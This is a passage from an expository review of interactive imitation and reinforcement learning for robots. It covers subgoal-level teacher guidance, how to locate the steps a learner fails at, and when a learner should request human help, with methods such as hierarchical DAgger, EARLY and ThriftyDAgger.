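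The term $Kc$ also limits the saving, because someone has to judge every attempt, including the successful ones. Suppose 50 attempts fail out of 1,000. With the values above, the flat learner needs 6,000 units of effort in total and the guided learner needs 2,500, or 42% as much. If the same 50 failures are spread over 10,000 attempts, the flat learner needs 15,000 units and the guided learner needs 11,500, or 77% as much. Software that can judge whole attempts reliably would remove most of the judging effort.

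The 30% figure compares two upper limits, so it doesn't predict the actual saving. Both limits allow for the same number of failed attempts, but the guided learner may need more attempts because it receives action labels for at most one subgoal in each, while the flat learner receives corrections to every part. The theorem also requires finite lists of policies and a teacher whom the learner can match exactly. A neural network that learns from a person's answers may meet neither condition, and Le and colleagues used neural networks in their experiments.

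The method also assumes that if the learner chooses every subgoal correctly and passes every check, the whole task succeeds. This assumption can fail with awkwardly held earbuds like those in the study by Su and colleagues. The teacher would pass the pick-up, fail the insertion, and label actions for inserting a badly held earbud, although the mistake came earlier.

### The maze

Le and colleagues first tested the method on mazes of 16 rooms in a four-by-four grid, with lava for walls. The learner had 100 steps to reach a target at least 40 steps away, and the doors, start and target differed between mazes. The subgoals were to enter the next room to the north, south, east or west, or to go to the target. A typical route took 10 to 12 subgoals of about five steps each. For such a route, the effort formula gives a ratio of about one half.

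Hierarchically guided DAgger consistently had the highest success rate, and approached 100% on unseen mazes in under 1,000 training episodes. It required less expert effort than the other imitation methods, and only a fraction of the action labels that flat DAgger used. The expert gave most of those action labels early in training. Once the learner could get from room to room, the expert mainly labelled which room to enter next. Behaviour cloning also did better with subgoals than without them, even though it doesn't involve querying the expert.

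The teacher in these experiments was a program that computed the best route through each maze, so its answers were always right. The reported effort is a count of labels and checks, weighted by how much work each was assumed to take. The experiments therefore show that asking questions in this order reduces the number of answers needed, but they don't measure how long a person would take to answer or how often they would be wrong.

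### Montezuma's Revenge

Reinforcement learning can replace the action labels. The teacher then labels only subgoals, and the learner practises each one by trial and error, with a reward for completing it. After a failed attempt, the learner keeps its experience only up to the first wrongly chosen subgoal. In the maze, this hybrid needed more subgoal labels than the version with action labels, because trial and error was slower and more attempts failed. It is meant for tasks where action labels are unavailable or take too much effort to collect.

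Le and colleagues tested it on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which reinforcement learning without subgoals often scores zero. The four subgoals were to reach the bottom of a staircase, fetch a key, return to the staircase and open a door. Together they take more than 200 actions.

The researchers ran the hybrid 100 times, with a limit of 4 million game frames per run. It learned the first two subgoals in 89 runs and the first three in 81. The last subgoal, the door, was the hardest, and almost half the runs failed to learn it in time. Le and colleagues attribute this to the length of that stage and suggest dividing it further. A comparison method used reinforcement learning to choose the subgoals as well. This method never mastered fetching the key, even when given only the first two subgoals to learn. It often chose the wrong subgoal and then trained on the unhelpful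 experience that followed.

This test took little human effort. A person supplied the order of the four subgoals once, along with simple detectors that counted changed pixels in a small area of the screen. Software then produced all the subgoal labels, more than 20,000 of them in six of the runs. The person didn't need to be able to play the game. This worked because the right order never changes. A single list would not be enough in the maze, where the right next room depends on the layout.

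In their 2019 survey of human guidance, Zhang and colleagues describe the answers in hierarchical guidance as feedback from human trainers. The method is meant to work that way, but no person gave the answers during training in either experiment.

### Subgoals chosen by people

In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Shen (2018) also limited demonstrations to failed subgoals. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then acts to maximise that reward. A person first names the subgoals, which are states that nearly every successful route passes through, such as the doorway between two rooms. The learner starts with one full demonstration and attempts the subgoals in order. If it takes more than a set number of steps beyond the shortest possible route to a subgoal,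 it receives a demonstration of that part alone. It also uses its failures as examples of what to avoid.

Pan and Shen tested this method on grids of up to 32 by 32 squares and on a simulated car-parking task with about 5,000 states. It generally needed fewer demonstrated steps than a method that repeated the full demonstration after each failure. The choice of subgoals mattered, as randomly placed ones worked on a 12-by-12 grid but failed on a 16-by-16 one. Pan and Shen think random subgoals were less likely to fall near the critical states on the larger grid.

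People named the subgoals in these tests, but a shortest-path algorithm produced every demonstration. The definition of struggling also relies on knowing the shortest route, which a robot in a kitchen wouldn't know. The comparison with learning from a fixed set of demonstrations is even weaker, because that learner was trained on much more data for the same number of iterations. Pan and Shen acknowledge that it may have needed more training.

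Niu and Gu (2020) used human teachers in *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, a university course project. Five people aged 23 to 25 guided a simulated four-legged robot through a maze by pointing with a mouse to where it should go next. The robot already had a low-level policy for moving, so they taught only the choice of subgoals. Each person trained the robot for 100 episodes with each of three methods, in varying order.

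The baseline was ordinary DAgger at the upper level. One alternative trained several policies and started each episode where they disagreed most, which is a common way to look for informative questions. It did worse than the baseline, and participants found it more demanding. The other alternative did best, reaching a success rate above 60% in fewer than 100 episodes. Participants also rated it less physically demanding than the baseline.

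Niu and Gu call the winning method reward-based active learning, but it doesn't choose any questions, and the person still points out every subgoal. After a failed episode, the method always discards the last answer and discards earlier ones with decreasing probability (37% for the second-to-last, 14% for the one before that). The result is some evidence for filtering out data from late in a failed attempt, which resembles the rule in hierarchical guidance, but it is little evidence about asking fewer questions. Below a success rate of 50%, the baseline needed fewer human answers. The study also had only five participants, and the printed questionnaire repeats the question about success where one about effort should be, so it is unclear what the effort ratings measure.

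*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence that partial demonstrations save human time. A planning program moves the robot through the easy parts of a task, and a person steers it only through parts that are hard to plan, such as inserting one object into another. The person can work through a queue of robots, which reduces waiting for the planner. Fifteen people used this system and ordinary remote control for 10 minutes each on three tasks. On a coffee-making task, they produced an average of 28.7 demonstrations with the planner and 11.2 without it. Across the three tasks, they produced about 2 to 4.5 times as many demonstrations with the planner.

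Policies trained on one person's 10 minutes of coffee demonstrations succeeded 90.7% of the time with the planner and 24.4% without it. Part of that gap arises because the planner also handled the easy parts during testing. On a three-part assembly task, the policies succeeded only 27.7% of the time with the planner and never without it. The study supports demonstrating only part of a task, but it doesn't test whether a learner can find the right part from its failures, because the researchers chose the hard segments in advance based on what the planner couldn't do.

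### When there is no clean list of subgoals

In all these studies, someone had already divided the task or could easily name the next subgoal. Many tasks have no obvious division. One option is to let teachers divide the task as they demonstrate it. Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* with 16 people, 14 of whom had never taught a robot by demonstration. The participants guided a robot arm by hand to move a carton from a box to a shop shelf. The robot couldn't place the carton on the shelf while holding it from above, so it had to put the carton down and grip it again from the side.

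Each person taught the task both as one continuous movement and in segments that they marked themselves. With segments, they could let the robot run up to the point where it failed and then demonstrate from there. Ten people got better results with segments, five with the continuous method, and one did equally well with both. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The average score was 65.5 with segments and 51.1 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

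Participants found teaching in segments more physically demanding but felt less time pressure. Mental demand did not differ significantly, although three people had trouble deciding where a segment should end. A missing boundary could make corrections harder. One participant marked seven boundaries, while the researchers' breakdown had ten. When that person tried to correct the robot partway through, it ran too far past the right place, and they had to start again.

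Software can also divide a demonstration, but its segments may not correspond to subgoals. When Ajanović and colleagues applied one such method to a participant's demonstration, the software put parts of fetching the carton and parts of placing it on the shelf in the same segment, because the arm passed through similar positions. A success label on that segment would mean little. The participant's own boundaries often matched the researchers' breakdown. This single example doesn't show how often automatic methods fail.

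Another option is to build the task from skills the robot already has. In *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), an uncertain learner shows the teacher which skill it plans to use and where, for example by marking on an image the object it would pick up. The teacher can approve the plan or supply the right one. If the robot was about to pick up the wrong object, the teacher can also relabel the plan as a correct example of fetching that object. As in hierarchical guidance, the teacher makes an easy judgment before giving an answer that takes more effort, but here the judgment comes before the robot acts, so it can prevent the failure. On four simulated tasks, the method matched or outperformed versions of DAgger that asked for a full answer every time, and it needed far fewer of those answers.

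People can also name subgoals more loosely, using language. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), people corrected a robot's choice of what to do next by speaking to it, and the robot then trained its upper-level policy on those corrections. Success at individual stages rose by 20 to 45 percentage points for bag packing and 15 to 25 points for plate cleaning. These corrections resemble the subgoal labels of hierarchical guidance, except that people give them while the robot is working.

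In 2026, researchers began to give AI models more of the checking. Su and colleagues still had a person define success at each bottleneck, but coding agents wrote the programs that ran the practice. The system asked a person for a label when an automatic verdict was uncertain. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a program to control the robot, and a vision model checked each subgoal from camera images. If a check failed, a person suggested a correction in ordinary language, such as gripping the cup from the top, and the system saved it as a reusable skill.

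Six people used this system to have a robot stand a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. On the second task, they gave an average of 4.67 corrections per trial when the system started with no saved skills, and 0.83 when it kept the skills from the first. With those skills, three of the six didn't need to give any. In separate tests on eight tasks, success averaged 81% after an expert's corrections and 38% when a vision-language model supplied the corrections instead, so people's advice was still valuable even when a model could do the checking. However, Chen and colleagues didn't compare the system with one in which people reviewed whole attempts without the subgoal checks, so their results don't show how much of the saving came from asking only about failed subgoals.

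## How does a learner find the subgoals it finds hard?

To find its weak subgoals, a learner needs a list of subgoals and a count of its failures at each. The counts are noisy and can mislead the learner about which step is weak. Even accurate counts aren't enough to decide what to ask about, because a teacher's time may do more good at a subgoal the learner already reaches fairly often.

### Where the list of subgoals comes from

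A person can write the list of subgoals, as in the study by Su and colleagues, and define for each one the situations in which it starts and what counts as success. Both definitions are needed to measure a subgoal's success rate.

Software can also divide demonstrations into segments. In *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck*, Takizawa, Karino and colleagues (2025) recorded where an operator looked while steering a robot remotely. People doing such work fixate on one relevant place at a time, so the software starts a new segment whenever the operator's gaze shifts to another place. Picking up an object and putting it down then become separate segments.

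Next, the software trains a model to predict the operator's actions from only the small region around the point of gaze. The predictions are poor while the robot's hand is outside that region and improve once the hand enters it. The software cuts each segment where the predictions improve, which separates a rough reach from the precise work that follows. Takizawa and colleagues call this moment in the motion a bottleneck, though the robot may rarely fail there.

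*GORDON* (2026) divides demonstrations into segments without needing gaze data. It trains a reward model on full demonstrations and cuts them where the predicted reward passes from one stage to another. It then trains a separate reward model for each segment, so the learner can measure its success on that segment alone.

A language model can also propose subgoals from the instruction. In *SEES* (2026), which trains simulated kitchen robots, the model receives the instruction and three camera images and writes an ordered list of steps. The list matched a reference in 63 of 64 test cases. In the other case, the model wrote that a tool was on the counter when it was in an open drawer. Another model wrote programs to check whether each step had succeeded, and their results agreed with the official ones in 95.9% of attempts on 18 simple tasks. Those programs read the simulator's exact state, whereas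 a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate the kitchen's state from its cameras.

Dividing a task into steps can lower a robot's success rate. Before any further training, running familiar tasks as separate steps lowered success from 10.2% to 9.5% with one robot policy and from 20.4% to 17.6% with another. The researchers suggest this happened because the policies had learned these tasks whole and had never been trained on many of the steps separately. A low success rate at one step may therefore partly reflect how the task was divided.

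### Estimating success rates from few attempts

Suppose the robot grips the cup in 12 of 20 attempts and washes it in 15 of 20. The estimated success rates are 60% and 75%, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 39% to 78% for gripping and from about 53% to 89% for washing. These intervals overlap, so gripping may not be the harder subgoal. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many attempts.

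Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates introduces a downward bias. If five subgoals all have a true success rate of 80% and the robot tries each 20 times, the lowest estimate will average about 70%. A new measurement of that subgoal would probably be higher even if nobody had taught the robot anything. The robot therefore needs fresh attempts both to confirm a bottleneck and to measure what teaching achieved.

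Later subgoals provide even less data. The grip succeeds 60% of the time, so the robot needs about 34 errands to get 20 attempts at washing. At 10%, it would need about 200.

In a simulator, the learner can skip the earlier steps. The system in *SEES* saves the situations that arise just before each step and later starts practice from them. A physical robot has to carry out the earlier steps first. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024) studied robots that choose what to practise in their free time, and one robot had to carry out up to 19 skills in a row for a single attempt at sweeping toys into a bin. The robot also keeps improving, so its older attempts no longer reflect its present ability. A single round of practice gives too few attempts to estimate that ability reliably, so Kumar and colleagues use a statistical model that tracks how each skill's success rate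 changes from round to round.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

The simplest rule is to attribute a failed attempt to the first step that stops the robot from continuing, and to ignore the steps it never reached. *SEES* applies this rule automatically by adding a predictor to the policy that detects when a step is complete. In an audit of 100 attempts, the predictor correctly identified the first failed step, or that no step had failed, 92% of the time. A general vision-language model that judged completion from camera images was correct 45% of the time. It also judged the step complete in 17.7% of cases where it was unfinished, compared with 3.3% for the predictor.

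The robot may stop at a later step than the one that went wrong, as with the badly held earbuds. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a failure to an irreversible event, such as a fall, if there is one, and otherwise to the earliest mistake that was never corrected. This takes more judgment than noting where the robot stopped, because someone has to go through the whole recording.

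*Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) describes a way to isolate such causes by experiment. The system first solves each step alone, then joins neighbouring steps in pairs, then joins the pairs. If two steps work separately but fail together, the fault lies in the handoff between them. If this happened with the earbuds, the useful demonstration would be a pick-up that leaves the earbud ready to insert.

Counting failures also favours early steps, because more attempts reach them. Suppose a task has two steps, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4. Out of 100 attempts, 50 fail at the first step and 30 at the second, so the first looks harder by this measure. But perfecting the second step would raise the whole task's success rate from 20% to 50%, compared with 40% for perfecting the first. A learner should record how often it reached each step as well as how often it failed there.

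### Do failures cluster at one step?

Focused help is most useful when failures cluster. To measure how much they cluster, Wang and colleagues tested eight coding agents, which are language-model systems that write and run programs, on controlling simulated robots. They divided 427 hard tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge and putting a tomato inside, and had AI agents label the stage where each failed attempt went wrong.

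When two of the three strongest agents failed the same test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time on average, compared with the 31% expected by chance given that early stages fail more often. The first stage was the most common failure stage in 65% of the 264 tests that had a single most common one. Some later stages were also clearly hard. In one task, seven of the eight agents caught a thrown ball in a cup and then failed to catch it a second time.

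Each agent attempted each test only once, so the comparisons show that some stages are hard for many systems, but not how consistently a single learner would fail at the same stage, which is what a teacher needs to know. The frequent failures at the first stage are also a reason to keep measuring, since the difficulty of later stages can't be measured until the learner gets past the first.

### The gain from a minute of teaching

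By the product rule, raising one subgoal's success rate from $p$ to $p + \Delta$ multiplies the success rate of the whole task by $1 + \Delta/p$, if the other rates stay the same. If the teaching takes $t$ minutes, the best subgoal to ask about is the one with the largest value of

$$\frac{\Delta}{p\,t} .$$

Suppose ten minutes of teaching would raise one subgoal's success rate from 0.80 to 0.90, or another's from 0.50 to 0.55. The first improvement raises whole-task success by 12.5% of its current value and the second by 10%, so the easier subgoal is the better choice. If the harder subgoal needed only five minutes for the same improvement, teaching it would raise whole-task success by 2% per minute, compared with 1.25% for the easier one, and it would be the better choice. A low success rate counts in a subgoal's favour, because $p$ is in the denominator, but it doesn't outweigh a large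 difference in how fast the subgoals improve.

Kumar and colleagues built a similar rule into their robots, but it allocates practice time instead of teaching time. For each skill, the robot estimates its current success rate, predicts how much practice would raise it, and works out how much that would help with the tasks people are likely to give it. It then practises the skill with the largest predicted benefit, so skills used in many tasks count for more. In three simulated settings, robots needed less practice with this rule than with any of the seven alternatives tested.

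Practising the weakest skill can waste a robot's time. In one of their examples, a robot has to put a ball on a slanted table, but the ball rolls off whenever the robot places it there directly. A robot that always practised its weakest skill could spend all its free time on that placement, when the solution is to put a ring on the table first and set the ball inside it.

The hard part of the rule is predicting $\Delta$. *GUILD* (2026), on guiding people towards the most useful demonstrations, warns that data can be relevant to a task without improving the policy, so its method checks how much earlier data helped before proposing what to collect next.

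### Hard or impossible?

A robot that succeeds at a subgoal 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so that many failures don't show that the subgoal is impossible. The gain rule doesn't help either, because dividing by a success rate of zero makes any improvement look infinitely valuable. That is right in the sense that the task can't succeed without the subgoal, but it doesn't show whether teaching would help.

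A demonstration is a more direct test, because a teacher who reaches the subgoal by steering the same robot shows that it is possible. If the teacher also keeps failing, the task may need a different route, as with the ring on the slanted table.

Giving an agent more information or more tries can also show that a task it failed was possible. The strongest agent tested by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, solved 303 of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's full state and restart without limit. With only the robot's sensors, and usually no restarts, it failed 191 of those 303, although all 191 were within the robot's physical abilities.

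#### Learning progress

*Learning progress* is the recent rise in a learner's competence at a task. Choosing what to practise by learning progress avoids subgoals that are already mastered and those where practice has no effect. In *Strategic Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2013), a simulated arm used learning progress to choose both what to learn and whom to ask. It learned to throw a ball to different places and to place it at different angles. It could explore alone or ask one of three teachers, then either copy the teacher's movement or find its own way to the same result. One teacher was an expert in throwing and two in placing, but one placing expert's movements didn't suit the robot's body.

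The robot tracked its progress separately for each kind of result and each way of learning. It learned throwing early, which was easy, and later concentrated on placing. It seldom asked the throwing expert about placing. It also seldom copied the unsuitable teacher's movements, but it did learn from the results that teacher showed. Over time it asked for less help. Its final errors across both skills were lower than those of robots that explored alone or learned from a single teacher in a single way.

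The teachers were sets of demonstrations prepared in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure human effort. Learning progress is also an imperfect guide to when to ask for help. A robot that has never gripped a cup shows no progress at gripping, just as it would if gripping were impossible, yet one demonstration might get it started. Tracking progress separately for each teacher reduces this problem, but only if the robot asks at least once.

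### Asking for demonstrations of uncertain cases

Other learners choose their requests based on how uncertain they are. *Goal-Driven Active Learning* (Bougie and Ichise, 2022) had a simulated robot ask for *goal-driven demonstrations*, which show how to reach one particular goal, such as moving an object to a given position. The robot tries to reach the goal itself and asks only if it fails and is also unsure what the teacher would have done. If it asked after every failure, it would soon use up its query budget on similar goals.

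On a pick-and-place task, the robot made an average of nine of the 20 requests it was allowed. It learned faster than methods that started with 128 demonstrations, and its final performance was similar to theirs. On harder tasks with a simulated hand, it was allowed 50 requests, while the comparison methods received 400 demonstrations. Bougie and Ichise call this guidance less expensive and more intuitive than ordinary demonstrations. A trained policy gave all the demonstrations, so they didn't test that claim with people.

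#### EARLY

*Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou and Eiben, 2024) measured human effort. Its method, EARLY, estimates the learner's uncertainty over a whole attempt. At each step, a reinforcement learner predicts the total reward still to come. After the step, it compares that prediction with the reward it received plus its new prediction. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*. EARLY averages the size of this error over the attempt. If the average is high compared with the last 20 attempts, the learner asks for a full demonstration from the most uncertain starting point among those attempts.

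EARLY was tested on three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 60 demonstrations. When a planning program gave the demonstrations, EARLY reached expert-level performance on all three. On the easiest, this took about 40,000 steps of practice. A method that asked about isolated states needed about 80,000, and one that received random demonstrations beforehand needed about 97,000.

Eighteen people then taught the easiest task with a joystick, using each of the three methods. EARLY took less than half as much of their time as choosing the starting points themselves, and about 28% as much as answering requests about isolated states. They rated EARLY's mental demand at 4.6 on average, compared with 9.1 for choosing starting points and 8.3 for isolated states. No other workload rating differed significantly.

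When participants chose the starting points themselves, half tried to spread them evenly, and only four looked for critical ones. Some of the time saved probably came from participants not having to choose. The gain in learning speed over random demonstrations is also hard to interpret, because that method used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

Temporal-difference error measures how wrong the learner's predictions are, not how hard a subgoal is. A robot that always drops the cup and has learned to expect this would have a low error, so the error would not prompt it to ask for help. Recording success rates as well would catch such cases.

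The experiments in *RECALL* (2026) support asking for help at uncertain moments with larger robot policies, which take in camera images and written instructions. Given the same tasks and amount of data, demonstrations from uncertain situations improved a policy more than demonstrations from the usual starting positions ($p = 0.0001$). The advantage was smaller when the researchers kept the data scaling from the policy's earlier training.

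### Hardest first or gradually harder?

A *curriculum* is an order of practice that starts with easy cases and moves to harder ones. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025) applies a curriculum to requests for demonstrations. The learner receives one full demonstration and begins practising near its end, close to the goal. As the learner improves, it starts from further back. Each time it requests another demonstration, it asks for one from a new starting point about as far from the goal as the point where its practice currently starts.

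In four simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach around obstacles or push a cube around them. The learner could request ten demonstrations, and it achieved 100% success on three tasks and over 90% on the fourth. EARLY also achieved 100% on the easiest task, but needed about 70,000 steps of practice, compared with the learner's 22,000. It failed to solve one of the other tasks and achieved about 40% on the remaining two.

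Hou and Eiben also divided 26 people into two groups, one answering requests from the curriculum method and the other from EARLY. The curriculum group took about 40% as long to give ten successful demonstrations, with a median of 5 failed tries compared with 11 in the EARLY group. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. When participants later chose their own demonstrations for the same task, policies trained on those demonstrations had a median success rate of 90% in the curriculum group and 0% in the EARLY group.

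These results don't isolate the effect of the order. The two methods used different learning algorithms, and each group's later demonstrations went to that group's own method. Early requests in the curriculum started close to the goal, so the demonstrations were shorter and left less room for mistakes. The measured time ran from the start of training to the last demonstration, so it included the robot's practice time. The curriculum method also needs a way to put the robot and objects into any chosen position, which is easy in a simulator but may need a person's help in the real world.

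*SEES* provides the best direct test of choosing the weakest step to practise. It trained a policy for two rounds on a task that involved scrubbing a cutting board. In each round, the system practised one step by reinforcement learning, and each selection rule got the same amount of training.

| Step chosen for practice | First round | Second round | Whole-task success in 50 new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
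| None | – | – | 18% |
| Random | Release | Navigate | 28% |
| Most reliable | Pick up | Release | 34% |
| Most frequent cause of failure | Scrub | Navigate | 64% |

The gap between 64% and 34% is too large for the choice of test scenes to explain. However, the comparison covers one task, apparently with a single training run for each rule. Practising the most reliable step worked slightly better than practising a random one, which suggests that small differences in this comparison mean little. Across 16 multi-step tasks, three rounds of practice on the most frequent causes of failure raised success from 9.5% to 13.1% with one policy and from 17.6% to 21.8% with the other, but the researchers didn't compare selection rules on that larger set. No teacher took part, so the experiments tested where to practise but didn't measure how much human time the rule would save.

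*Mulligan* (2026) applies a similar rule to demonstrations. Almost all of one policy's failures came from a small region of starting situations, even though its training data had covered the starting situations evenly. The method collects new demonstrations at such failures, beginning with the earliest stage and the most severe failures. *Mulligan* also notes that a robot's own practice often works best in situations where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

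Both orders may have done well because a demonstration can help with a subgoal that the robot has never reached, whereas trial and error needs an occasional success to learn from. A learner can also combine the two orders by picking a subgoal by expected gain and then practising gradually harder versions of it. For the cup, the teacher could demonstrate the grip, and the robot could then practise closing its fingers with its hand already around the handle before practising the whole approach.

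## At what moment should the learner ask?

A robot that has identified the grip as its weak subgoal still has to decide when to ask for help. The household robot's grip succeeds more often than it fails, so asking before every grip would often be unnecessary. A learner-gated system therefore needs a signal it can compute during an attempt and a threshold at which that signal triggers a request.

Timing also affects how much the learner gains from help. Zhao, Li and colleagues point out in *TimelyDAgger* (2026) that a teacher who takes over too early spends time demonstrating things the robot already does well, such as reaching for a cup. If the teacher takes over too late, after the robot has gone wrong, the recording may leave out part of what the robot needed to learn. The teacher can complete the task in both cases, but the recordings are less useful.

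### Disagreement and distance from the teacher

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that learn the same task separately. They tend to agree in situations that resemble their training data and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of novelty. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) let a learner act only if the networks' disagreement was below one threshold and the distance between their average action and the teacher's was below another.

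The second test requires the teacher's action. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the teacher in this method as providing an action at every step, which would exhaust a person. Menda and colleagues, whose main aim was to make practice safe, note that the system needs the teacher's action only when the networks agree.

In a comparison on a simulated pendulum, each test let the learner act in the same share of situations. The disagreement test let it act near its training data, while the distance test let it act in scattered situations where its action happened to match the teacher's, and these were often dangerous. On a simulated running task, the disagreement test also produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training.

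However, the disagreement test treats familiar situations as safe, so it allows an error of any size if the situation is familiar enough. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail at bottlenecks, where even the teacher has to pass close to danger.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) uses the distance between the learner's action and the teacher's without asking the teacher each time. Its method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether that distance would exceed a set amount. This prediction may be easier to learn than driving, since the network might only have to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. In a racing simulator, the learner needed far fewer answers from the teacher than with DAgger. The teacher was a program, and the distance measured only steering, not braking.

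SafeDAgger tends to produce many very short interventions. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) explains that SafeDAgger also uses its predictor to end interventions, which may return control before the learner is ready. LazyDAgger uses the prediction only to start an intervention. While the teacher is in control, it compares the teacher's actions with those the learner would have taken, and it returns control once the distance between them falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds helps prevent control from switching back and forth constantly. On three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger.

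Even a perfect prediction of distance can be a poor measure of danger. A one-centimetre error hardly matters while the robot's hand crosses an empty table, but it can ruin the grip when the hand reaches the cup's handle.

### Rewards, values and irreversible mistakes

A reinforcement learner can also use its rewards to decide when to ask for help. In *Learning of Tool Force Adjustment Skills by a Life-sized Humanoid*, Kawamura, Murooka and colleagues had a robot compare its average reward over recent attempts with its average over the attempts just before them. If the ratio was no higher than a set threshold, the robot said "Help!" and a person guided its arms.

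The robot learned to saw wood this way, with a reward based on how closely the sound of its sawing resembled an expert's. It asked for help an average of 17 times in 110 attempts. For roughly the first 80 attempts, its reward rose faster than that of a robot learning without help, but both ended at about the same level. It also learned to plane wood, asking 32 times in 400 attempts, though the researchers didn't compare this with unaided learning.

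This rule works only between attempts, so it can't save a failing attempt or identify the step that failed. It also can't distinguish a stuck robot from one that has mastered the skill, because neither is improving. With a threshold of 1, a robot that succeeded every time would keep asking for help.

A learner can ask for help during an attempt when it is uncertain about its *action values*, the total future reward it predicts from taking each action. In active deep Q-learning with demonstration, Chen and colleagues had the learner make ten separate estimates of these values. If one estimate gives "left" a value of 1 and "right" a value of 0, while another gives the reverse, uncertainty is high because the estimates disagree about a choice that matters. If the values are instead 0.5 and 0.4 in one estimate and 0.4 and 0.5 in the other, the estimates still favour different actions, but uncertainty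 is low because the choice makes little difference. A second version of the method adds random noise to the network's last layer and measures how much the value of the chosen action varies.

The learner asks when its uncertainty is high compared with recent steps. Chen and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks, with partly trained networks as teachers, chosen because they were imperfect. In seven of the eight cases, the learner solved the task in fewer steps than one that asked at random. On the hardest task, landing a spacecraft, the version with noise took a median of 47,500 steps, compared with 160,000 for random requests and 355,000 with no teacher. But on a task that involved driving a car out of a valley, the same version took 230,000 steps, compared with 170,000 for random requests and 190,000 with no teacher.

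Some mistakes, such as dropping a cup that rolls out of reach, leave the robot unable to continue. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict whether a situation is still reversible. The learner asks for help when the predicted probability falls below one half, so it asks only once it is probably stuck. It learns to avoid such situations through a penalty on the actions that lead to them.

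When the learner asks, a person resets the scene and labels the recent situations as reversible or irreversible. Once an attempt becomes irreversible, it stays that way, so the person can find where it changed by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A recording of 1,000 steps takes about ten checks. In a simulated maze, about 3,260 labels were enough to cover 200,000 situations. On two simulated object-handling tasks, the learner needed only 80 and 124 resets, roughly one every 25,000 steps.

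Xie and colleagues note that their method still needs thousands of labels. The learner may also ask for help too late if it meets few irreversible situations early in training, because the network can then misclassify them as reversible. The signal also misses failures that the robot can retry. If the robot fails to grip a cup a hundred times in a row but the cup stays on the table, it never asks for help, because every failure is reversible.

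### ThriftyDAgger

Hoque and colleagues developed ThriftyDAgger, a learner-gated method, after LazyDAgger. The learner uses both novelty and an estimate of success to decide when to ask. It starts with behaviour cloning on demonstrations, then alternates between acting and asking.

To measure novelty, it trains an ensemble of policies on different random samples of the teacher's data. At each step, it computes how much the policies' actions vary, averaged over the action's components, such as movement in each direction.

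To measure risk, it trains another network to estimate the chance of reaching the goal. If $s$ is the situation and $a$ the learner's proposed action,

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimated probability of eventual success if the learner stays in control. During training, the target for $\hat Q$ is 1 when the goal is reached. At every other step, it is the estimate for the next step multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. News of success or failure therefore spreads back to the steps that led to it. Discounting also makes distant success count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, certain success 100 steps away would have a value of only 0.37 and thus a risk of 0.63, so $\gamma$ must be very close to 1 if risk is to mean danger rather than distance from the goal.

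#### Setting the thresholds

The person chooses a budget $\alpha$, which is the share of steps at which the learner should request an intervention. The system sets its thresholds from the budget and its own data.

| Decision | Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for help | Novelty is above the threshold, or | The level that a share $\alpha$ of the situations the learner has visited exceed |
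| | risk is above the threshold | The same, for risk |
| Hand control back | The distance between the learner's and teacher's actions is below the threshold, and | The average distance in the teacher's data after the latest training |
| | risk is below the threshold | The median risk in situations the learner has visited |

With a budget of 0.01 and 10,000 past situations, the learner asks when a situation is either more novel or riskier than about 9,900 of them. Since either condition is enough, the share of situations that trigger a request can approach twice the budget. In the peg test below, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

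The test for handing control back to the learner is stricter, requiring both that risk fall below the median and that the learner's action be close to the teacher's. Close agreement suggests that the situation is familiar enough to trust the risk estimate. The stricter test makes interventions longer but less frequent. The budget limits the number of requests but not how long the teacher stays in control.

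Because the thresholds are relative, a learner that fails almost everywhere asks about as often as one that rarely fails. The person has to raise the budget for the weaker learner. Gao and colleagues also point out that the method depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

#### Why risk catches a familiar bottleneck

Suppose all 30 demonstrations show the robot's fingers closing on the handle. Every network in the ensemble has learned from many examples of this moment, so the networks agree and novelty is low. But a secure grip allows an error of only a few millimetres, and the action they agree on may be five millimetres off. The risk estimate also depends on how earlier attempts turned out, so it will be high if attempts with the fingers in that position often ended with the cup on the floor.

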